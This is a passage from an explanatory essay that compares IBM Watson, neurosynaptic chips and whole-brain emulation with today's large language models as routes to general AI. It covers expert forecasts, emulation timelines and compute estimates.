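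The current products have even less in common with the quiz machine. In May 2023 IBM introduced watsonx, a platform on which companies can adapt and run AI models, manage data and check that their AI follows regulations. Its models are large language models, including IBM's own Granite series, one of which ran on the NorthPole chips. The models generate answers word by word from patterns learned in training, without DeepQA's search and scoring. Any general abilities watsonx has therefore come from a different line of research and can't be credited to Watson's method.

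### Failures of method, data and marketing

The failure of Watson's method is the most relevant to general AI. After nearly six years of work, Watson for Oncology covered seven types of cancer, and specialists had to prepare it for each one. Updating it was also slow. Mark Kris, who led Watson's training at Sloan Kettering, said that treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had recently changed within a week of a conference presentation, but that Watson could not "turn around on a dime like that". His team had to add new literature and new cases, while an oncologist could read the results and change a prescription the next day.

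Watson's trouble with medical records also counts against its generality. The records were messy, but that doesn't fully explain the trouble, because doctors read the same notes every day. Strickland (2019), in *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care*, quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as saying that AI systems of the time could not understand ambiguity in medical texts or notice subtle clues that a doctor would. Later language models are much better at this, so the weakness came from the methods of the period.

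The shortage of outcome data would limit even a very intelligent system, which can't reliably work out the best treatment for a small subgroup if hospitals don't record or share what happened to enough comparable patients. Whether a country has approved a drug, or its insurers will pay for it, also doesn't depend on a machine's intelligence, though a more general system might have taken such limits into account once someone explained them. Hospitals that tried to supply this knowledge ran into another problem. After Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok added Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer, its doctors saw little point in getting recommendations based on rules they already used.

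Marketing helps to explain why so many people thought Watson was becoming general. If one system had won a quiz, then learned to advise on cancer, then learned to handle insurance claims, its growing range would have been evidence for general AI. Watson was instead a set of separate products, each with its own engineering and training, and no single one had that range.

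## What experts predicted, and how the predictions turned out

Surveys of researchers are a better guide to what informed people believed than the optimism of companies and project leaders, who had products to sell and grants to win. Two surveys, one from 2011 and one from 2012 to 2013, asked how general AI would arrive as well as when.

### Surveys that asked about the route

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 replies to a questionnaire given out at a machine intelligence conference on 16 January 2011, a response rate of about 41%. One question asked how closely the first human-level machine would resemble a human brain. Of the 32 people who answered it, 8 expected something extremely close to biology, such as a whole-brain emulation, 12 expected a machine substantially inspired by the brain, and 12 expected a completely artificial one. With so few answers,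 this result can't be statistically distinguished from an even split.

The questionnaire also asked what milestone would indicate that human-level AI was within five years. Of the 24 answers listed, eight mention emulating or uploading a brain, mostly an animal's. None mentions a brain-like chip or a quiz, although another question asked how likely Watson was to win at *Jeopardy!* the next month. The median answer was 64.5%. One person wrote that Watson had already won, which Sandberg and Bostrom attributed to confusion with a practice match. But according to Ferrucci, Watson had won the real match two days earlier.

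Sandberg and Bostrom call this an informal poll of a self-selected group. They also cite a 2009 survey at an AGI conference, where people strongly favoured designs that combine several approaches. That survey listed more methods, so the answers may depend a good deal on the options offered and on who is asked.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives much better evidence that predictions depend on who is asked. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

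| Group | Asked | Replied | Response rate | Chose whole-brain emulation | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | – | 2048 |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 46% | 2040 |
| Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 | 10% | – | 2050 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 0% | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 29% | 2040 |

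The survey's respondents could select any number of research approaches that they thought might contribute most to such machines. Cognitive science ranked first with 47.9%. Integrated cognitive architectures (designs that join memory, reasoning and perception in one system) and algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience each got 42.0%. Artificial neural networks got 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%. Whole-brain emulation got 29.0%, slightly less than "other methods currently completely unknown".

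The percentages add up to about 470, so people ticked nearly five options on average, and each tick is therefore a weak endorsement. Some people may also have ticked carelessly, because about 30 chose "no method will ever contribute to this aim" but only 7 said that the chance of such machines would never reach 50%.

Emulation was the only approach on which the groups differed significantly. The percentages imply that about 49 people chose it, 33 of them from the AGI conferences. Without that group, the overall share would fall from 29% to about 16%. None of the most-cited authors chose emulation. Only 29 of them replied, but if a tenth of such authors favoured it, the chance of that result would have been only about 5%.

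The AGI group may have been unusually receptive. Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted the conferences it attended, and Bostrom had co-written the emulation roadmap. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only the 29 most-cited authors counted as leading AI experts. The survey may also have missed sceptics. Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part, calling the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers are weak evidence.

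Neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets each got less than 40%. In hindsight they deserved more votes, since today's most general systems depend on all three. But the most-cited authors showed no interest in emulation, and that judgment has held up well.

The later large surveys seem to have dropped the question about routes and mainly cover dates and milestones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a survey from late 2019, reports a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 50% chance by 2047 that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. The same question had produced a date of 2060 a year earlier, so the forecast is a rough guide at best.

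### Forecasts held to their own words

Individual forecasts are easier to check than survey medians, as long as the wording is exact. Markram, in *Supercomputing the brain's secrets*, a TED talk from July 2009, promised a brain within ten years. An article by Markram (2012) came with a more careful forecast. IBM's target for its chips appears in IBM Research's *IBM's first cognitive computing chips mimic functions of the brain* (2011). In April 2010 Terrence Sejnowski took an optimistic view of reverse-engineering the brain in Scientific American, and the science writer John Horgan answered him in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*

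| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 | Reverse-engineering the brain will help to produce human-level AI | End of the 2020s | Open, but AI has advanced by other means |
| Markram, 2009 | On building a brain: "We can do it within 10 years" | July 2019 | Missed |
| Modha, 2009 | The largest supercomputer will simulate the "basic elements of a human brain in real time" (Sejnowski's summary) | 2019 | Missed |
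| Sejnowski, 2010 | First results of reverse-engineering the brain within the decade are "becoming increasingly plausible" | None of his own | Too vague to fail |
| Horgan, 2010 | On predictions of artificial brains: "there is no reason to believe them now" | None | Right about brain simulation |
| IBM Research, 2011 | "ten billion neurons and hundred trillion synapses" in one kilowatt and under two litres | None | Not reached |
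| Markram, 2012 | Digital brains "may be able to represent" one brain cell "or even the whole brain" | 2020 | A good model of one cell would satisfy it |
| Eon Systems, 2026 | Emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons | March 2028 | Open |

Markram said that if his team succeeded, it would send a hologram to speak at TED. *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) noted ten years later that he had not succeeded. Markram later explained that he had never meant to make an artificial intelligence, only a test bed for experiments, which is hard to reconcile with a hologram that talks to an audience. He also blamed political resistance for slowing the project.

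The original promise looks doubtful even on the talk's own figures. Markram said that a few equations were enough to simulate the cortex and that the difficulty was computing power, because each neuron needed a laptop. His model had about 10,000 neurons, and a human brain has 8.6 million times as many. If computers had become a thousand times more powerful in ten years, he would still have been short by a factor of 8,600, so he would have needed a far larger machine or much simpler neurons. He also lacked a complete wiring diagram, which either approach would have required.

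Fudan University later simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, but the model was not the "detailed, realistic computer model" that Markram had described, and it ran much too slowly for Modha's forecast. Schons explains that the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers and gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average. The simulation covered about five minutes of biological time.

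Sejnowski was more cautious than Horgan made him sound. He thought computers might one day be powerful enough, and knowledge of the brain complete enough, to build devices that work on the same principles as the brain, such as cars that drive better than people. He also wrote that the simulations expected by 2019 would at best resemble "a baby brain, or perhaps a psychotic one". Horgan's main argument was that nobody knew what to include in a simulation. He compared the existing models to the imitation planes that Melanesian islanders built from palm fronds after the Second World War, which had the right shape but could not fly. The comparison was unkind but fair about how the models functioned, and the data problem he described is still the main one.

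Horgan also replied in Scientific American to Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, who argued that computers would soon match the brain's processing power and then surpass it. Horgan objected that the brain may process information at levels above and below the neuron, and may use codes that change with experience. In 2011, Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a related objection, which they called the "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about a system like the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, so understanding does not speed up as computer chips do. Fifteen years later, Allen looks largely right about the brain. But AI did not have to wait for neuroscience, so slow progress in understanding brains was a weak reason to expect slow progress in AI.

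### IBM's kilowatt and Eon's mouse

IBM never set a date for its chip target. HotHardware's *IBM Unveils Cognitive Computing Chips* (2011) calls it a "long-term goal", and in 2014 IBM still hoped to reach 100 trillion synapses "and beyond". The forecast therefore can't be shown to be false yet, but TrueNorth gives an idea of how far IBM was from the target.

- Modha reported a million neurons at 70 milliwatts. Ten billion neurons would therefore take 10,000 chips and 700 watts, which is within the one-kilowatt limit if the links between chips use little power.
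- Those chips would have only about 2.7 trillion synapses. For 100 trillion, IBM would need some 373,000 chips and 26 kilowatts.
- To fit into two litres, each chip would have to take up only about 5 cubic millimetres, with no space for wiring or cooling.

Intel's newer machine, Hala Point, has about a ninth of the neurons and 1/780 of the synapses that IBM was aiming for, and draws up to 2.6 kilowatts. IBM probably gave up that target when it designed NorthPole, which has no spiking neurons. IBM did meet DARPA's narrower target of a million neurons.

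In 2013 IBM's Modha described Watson as "left brain", or symbolic and analytical, and the SyNAPSE chips as "right brain", or more perceptive. Scientific American reported that IBM eventually wanted to merge the two into one system. The closest result is IBM's Granite language model running on NorthPole, but this combination uses neither Watson's method nor TrueNorth's spikes.

The Decoder reported in March 2026 that Eon Systems planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Computing power should not prevent this, since Schons estimates that about 20 GPUs could run a mouse model with the simplest kind of neuron. The lack of a complete wiring diagram is a much bigger problem. A project funded by the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about one-thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033. Unless another group maps the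 brain much sooner, Eon will have to infer most of the connections, as Blue Brain did.

Eon's record is another reason for caution. The claim of 91% accuracy discussed earlier came from Andregg (2026), not from careless reporters. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* says that the uploaded fly "has 91% behavior accuracy". Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* asks researchers to agree on definitions and success criteria for each kind of emulation. Without them, Eon could meet its deadline with a model that has 70 million neurons and a few hand-tuned behaviours, and critics would again say that it was not an emulation.

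### When an emulation might arrive

Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or larval zebrafish could arrive in three to eight years (2029 to 2034). If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. He calls both these dates optimistic and says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay a human emulation until nearly 2100. The human emulation would represent a typical brain, built from many people's data, rather than a copy of a particular person's.

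An Allen Institute article from May 2026 gives the same three to eight years for the fly and zebrafish, and "a few decades" for a human. The article isn't independent support, because it describes the report that Schons led and Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute co-authored. It also says that scientists now expect human emulation to happen eventually, but it cites no survey of neuroscientists. Schons based his dates on technological trends and dozens of conversations with experts.

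His estimates depend on several things going right:

- Software has to take over nearly all the checking of traced neurons. Google Research's *a connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* reports faster and more accurate tracing, but says that a fly brain still needs years of human effort.
- In mammals, the unproven method of inferring neurons' activity from their structure and molecules has to work.
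- Somebody has to pay. Schons suggests about \$100 million for the fly or fish stage, while only a few hundred researchers in the world now work on emulation.
- The biology must not turn out much worse than expected. If an accurate neuron model needs hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few, the dates will slip.

AI could change these dates more than anything else by speeding up research. Schons expects it to help a great deal with some steps but doubts that the gains will multiply, because the work is a long chain of steps, many of which involve handling tissue. If a 20-year project were half analysis and programming and half laboratory work, the laboratory work would still take ten years even if AI reduced the rest to nothing.

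The 2026 memo cited earlier for its computing estimates broadly accepts Schons's dates and adds a forecast for AI. It predicts general AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, so human emulation would most likely come later. That order depends heavily on the AI forecast. If general AI instead arrived in 2047, the 2023 survey's date, it would come at about the same time as human emulation on Schons's optimistic timeline. But the survey used a very demanding definition, under which machines had to do every task better than human workers and cost less. The delays that Schons allows for would also push emulation well past 2047.

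According to the memo, general AI could produce an emulation in six months, very optimistically, or more realistically in over a year. Preparing the tissue takes several weeks however many machines are available, and cultured neurons need months to mature. A team would also want to test the whole process on mice before scanning a person, because scanning destroys the brain and nobody could take a missed measurement afterward.

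If that is roughly right and general AI arrives in the early 2030s, human emulation might follow well before the late 2040s, the date Schons gave. In that case general AI would have sped up emulation, so emulation could not have been the route to general AI. According to the memo, funding on the scale of current AI spending, hundreds of billions of dollars, could bring emulation forward considerably and might change the order. But its author thinks nobody is likely to spend that much before general AI arrives.

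## How the three routes compare with today's general-purpose models

Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude models, now handle a wider range of tasks than any other AI systems. Their developers built them without a brain simulation, a neurosynaptic chip or DeepQA.

### One network, trained on text and then on tasks

Developers first split a huge collection of text into tokens. The network reads the tokens up to some point and gives a probability to every possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, its loss over $N$ tokens is

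$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i.$$

Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. A network that gave every correct token a probability of 10% would have a loss of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. The text that the network learns to predict includes recipes, proofs, court judgments and computer programs, so this single objective rewards many different skills. For example, a network that can do the sum on a page will predict the next digit better than one that can't.

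The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program or another grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models skills such as solving science problems, writing code and acting as helpful assistants. People still choose the tasks and design the scoring, but each new skill goes into the same network.

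METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 of the software tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Most of the recent growth in horizons therefore seems to be in this harder range.

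Mathematics is another measure of today's general-purpose models. In autumn 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the announcement, whose author describes "working with Claude" on the proof and says the method easily extends much further.

These results come from fields where someone can check the answer, and models are weaker where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Work inside companies is messier than a benchmark, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80%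 success rate, horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

The breadth of today's general-purpose models is uneven, and whether it amounts to general AI still depends on the definition. But one general method has handled more kinds of task with each version, which none of the three older programmes achieved.

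### Quiz questions without a quiz machine

*Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) reports a test in which a language model had to answer every one of 529,939 *Jeopardy!* clues from 41 years of the show. The model was Qwen2.5-14B, which is fairly small and was released by the Chinese company Alibaba in 2024. Its 14 billion weights take up 9 gigabytes, about 5 bits each, and it runs on a good home computer, while Watson needed 90 servers.

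Qwen got 67.0% right. A program compared its answers with the official ones, so it marked some correct answers wrong because they were worded differently. Earlier samples suggest that a more flexible judge would raise the score to about 70%. Qwen's score is close to Watson's accuracy, which the paper gives as 75.4% on all clues but which was 71% in IBM's own test on unseen clues, described earlier.

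One reason for caution is that Qwen may have seen some of the clues in training, since fans have posted old clues and answers online for years. *Let's Play Jeopardy! with LLMs*, which describes a blogger's own quiz benchmark, mentions a widespread suspicion that training data contain parts of many popular tests. Testing Qwen only on clues broadcast after its release would remove this doubt. The strongest models of 2026, however, are much larger than Qwen and would almost certainly score higher.

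The bigger difference is how the two systems got their skill. Watson had more than 50 programs for scoring evidence and special procedures for puzzles. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (2014) describes the separate models IBM built for playing the game, which covered where Daily Doubles tend to be, how well people answer them, how people do on ordinary clues and on the last one, and which square they choose next. The team checked these models against Watson's final 55 practice games, played against very strong former contestants. This work made Watson a better player, but little of it was useful for anything else.

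Qwen has no part designed for *Jeopardy!*, and the same weights can also translate a letter or write a short program. The comparison slightly favors Qwen because the test covered only answering. Watson also had to decide when to buzz and how much to bet, and a language model would need further training or extra software to do that well.

Retrieval-augmented generation, which combines a language model with a search engine, still uses part of Watson's approach. The software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes an answer. As with Watson, people can update the system's knowledge by adding documents, and a poor search often leads to a poor answer.

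After the search, Watson extracted short candidate answers and had separate programs score each one. A language model processes the passages together and can combine them into an answer that none of them states. It can also use what it learned in training if the search finds nothing. Search-based question answering is older than both systems, so their resemblance probably comes from that earlier work and isn't good evidence that today's developers borrowed from DeepQA.

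### The chips that run the models

Developers train and run the leading models mainly on Nvidia's GPUs and similar processors, such as Google's TPUs. These chips are built to multiply large grids of numbers. They don't use spikes, but they share some features with neurosynaptic chips.

Keeping memory close to the processor is one of them. In a modern AI accelerator, stacks of memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, and the processor itself holds tens of megabytes for data it needs often. The LPU mentioned earlier keeps even more on the chip. But engineers have put small, fast memories beside processors since the 1960s, so they didn't need to study the brain to learn that moving data takes time and energy.

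Many large models are also sparsely active. In these "mixtures of experts", a small part of the network selects a few blocks of weights for each token and leaves the others idle. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion of Anthropic's training figures, Vladimir Nesov guesses that some of the company's Opus models use 450 billion weights for each token and have eight times as many in total. That would be 3.6 trillion weights, with seven-eighths of them idle for any given token.

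A mixture-of-experts model resembles a brain in which most neurons are silent, but it suits a GPU much better than a spiking network does. The model switches whole blocks on or off, so the GPU can still multiply large grids of numbers. In a spiking network, any single neuron may be active or silent at any time, and a GPU gains little from skipping scattered neurons. Researchers proposed mixtures of experts in 1991, long before IBM's chips, so this idea too seems to have developed separately from them.

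Like NorthPole, mainstream chips have moved to less precise numbers. According to Nesov, Nvidia's Rubin chips do 8-bit arithmetic 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, compared with twice as fast on older chips.

The hardware behind the leading models does not use the features particular to neurons: spikes, and synapses that change while the chip runs.

### What AI took from neuroscience

The study of brains has contributed to AI. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge at a particular place and angle. Other cells respond to an edge at the same angle even if it moves a little. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial neural network with alternating layers modelled on these two kinds of cell. Yann LeCun and others later trained similar networks by gradient descent, and these convolutional networks became the standard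 way to recognise images.

The idea of replay has a less clear history. When rats rest after exploring a maze, cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, repeat the firing patterns they produced in the maze. In 2015, DeepMind published a program that learned to play 49 Atari games partly by storing its experiences and training on random samples of them. This closely resembles replay in rats, but Long-Ji Lin had described the technique for machines in 1992, two years before the best-known evidence of the biological version. Neuroscience may have encouraged people to use the technique without being its source.

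In both examples, the useful idea was a simple principle that fits into a sentence or two. Hubel and Wiesel used electrodes to record a few cells at a time. Nobody needed a model of the whole visual cortex, and the networks that followed left out almost all other details of the cat's biology.

No leading AI system seems to have taken its design or abilities from a whole-brain model. A large simulation would be poorly suited to finding design principles, because its builders have to supply the wiring and learning rules themselves, and the simulation can't correct their guesses. A model wired from a real connectome is more promising. The fly's compass circuit has shown that particular wiring can matter for a particular function, but no such finding has yet improved a general-purpose model.

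Far more tools have passed from AI to brain modelling than the other way. Zanichelli and colleagues credit recent progress in brain modelling partly to GPUs, one of which can now simulate an insect's whole nervous system. They also credit software that automatically calculates how each setting affects a model's error, the same calculation AI developers use to train networks. AI programs also do much of the tracing of neurons in microscope images.

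### Eighty-three days of emulation

The human emulation with five compartments per neuron, estimated earlier, needs about $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations per second. It would therefore use $10^{26}$ operations in

$$\frac{10^{26}}{1.4 \times 10^{19}} \approx 7.1 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds, or about 83 days.}$$

Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that some used considerably less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). backslashN notes that the total includes reinforcement learning. Nesov adds that the company's largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

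So this emulation would use enough operations in less than three months to train a broadly capable language model. The comparison depends heavily on how much detail the emulation includes.

| Model of a human brain | Operations per second | Time to use $10^{26}$ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Point neurons, synapses updated only when spikes arrive | $4 \times 10^{15}$ | about 800 years |
| Five compartments, synapses updated only when spikes arrive | $3 \times 10^{17}$ | about 11 years |
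| Five compartments, all synapses updated at every step | $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ | 83 days |
| Level 5 of Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap | $10^{22}$ | 2.8 hours |
| Level 6 of the roadmap | $10^{25}$ | 10 seconds |

The training budget of one Claude model would simulate a brain for several lifetimes if point neurons were detailed enough, but for only 10 seconds if the simulation also had to track chemical concentrations.

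The comparison also sets the computation needed to train a model against the computation needed to run an emulation. A developer trains a model once and can then run many copies of it. An emulation copied from an adult would need no training, because the adult had already learned, but it would need $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations for every second it ran.

Comparing the computation needed to run each system is fairer, and it favours the language model even more. A model does about two operations per active weight for each token, so with 450 billion active weights, an outsider's guess by Nesov, it would do $9 \times 10^{11}$ operations per token. At 100 tokens a second, that is $9 \times 10^{13}$ operations per second, about 150,000 times fewer than the emulation. This figure covers one conversation at an assumed speed and depends on Nesov's guess, but the gap is so large that even a big error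 would not close it.

The comparison is similar for the computation used in learning. An emulation that started as a newborn would use about $8 \times 10^{27}$ operations by age 18, or 80 times the $10^{26}$ used to train a large language model. With event-driven updating, it would use about $1.7 \times 10^{26}$, which is close to the language model's total.

Language models can use an H100's tensor cores, which make the chip about 15 times as fast at its theoretical peak. Because brain simulations can't use these cores, the emulation would need roughly 15 times as much chip time as a language model to do the same number of operations.

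The $10^{26}$ figure also leaves out much of the work of developing a model, such as experiments and abandoned runs. At 40% of an H100's peak speed and an assumed \$2 per chip-hour, $10^{26}$ operations would cost about \$140 million. Anthropic spent nearly \$10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of that money pays for serving customers, but a single training run is a small part of the total.

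The comparison shows that a computer can have broad ability without reproducing a brain's internal causal processes at this level of detail, since developers achieved it with far less computing than simulating a childhood would take. It doesn't show that an emulation would be less capable than Claude, or that $10^{26}$ operations are enough for general AI. It also can't show that emulation is impossible, because missing wiring diagrams and plasticity rules are bigger obstacles than the number of operations.

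Developers' freedom to change their designs helps to explain why the AI route moved faster. McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to better algorithms. AI developers can change any part of a network and keep the change if the results improve. People who build an emulation can leave out a feature of the brain only if they have good evidence that the brain's behaviour doesn't depend on that feature.

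### What brain-based work could still add

The best case for continued work on brains is that they still do some things far better than language models.

A brain that runs on 20 watts uses about 3,200 kilowatt-hours in 18 years. Training a model with $10^{26}$ operations would take about 19 million kilowatt-hours on H100s running at their theoretical speed and 700 watts each. That is roughly 6,000 times as much, and real training runs are less efficient. But millions of people can share one trained model, so its training energy per user may be small.

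A more serious problem for brain simulation is that copying a brain onto ordinary chips gives up the brain's efficiency. The 200,000 H100s needed for the clock-driven emulation would draw 140 megawatts, seven million times as much as the brain itself. The energy argument therefore supports research into better hardware but not brain simulation on existing hardware. NorthPole also shows that engineers can save a lot of energy without closely imitating neurons.

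The brain's ability to learn from little data is a stronger argument for studying it. Nesov's guess implies that an Opus model trained on about 27 trillion tokens. A child who heard 10 million words a year would have heard 180 million by the age of 18, so the model had more than 100,000 times as much language. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, this would count heavily against the model. The child also learns from sight, touch and action, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution, so the gap in total information is smaller. A trained model can also often pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. But a large difference probably remains, and AI developers would gain a lot from knowing how the brain learns from so little data.

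Continual learning may be the most useful thing AI developers could learn from brains. Developers usually freeze a model's weights before release. The model can use whatever is in its current input, and software can save notes for later, but the experience doesn't change the network. Developers can update the weights by training the model again, and Nesov thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic both do this. People learn a little from almost everything they do, usually without losing older skills. A learning rule that made this possible in AI would be valuable even if it came from a very small piece of brain.

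Whole-brain models lack this ability, so they can't pass it on. Most have fixed synapses, and where simulated flies did learn, researchers had supplied the learning rule. Experiments on how real synapses store memories seem more likely than a larger simulation to produce a useful principle, much as recordings from a few cells in a cat did for vision. If they succeed, AI developers could use the principle in an ordinary network years before anyone emulates a human brain.

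Zanichelli and colleagues mention another motive, the hope that AI with a brain-like structure would be easier to align with human values. That might justify pursuing emulation even if it arrives after general AI, but it doesn't affect whether emulation would produce general AI first.
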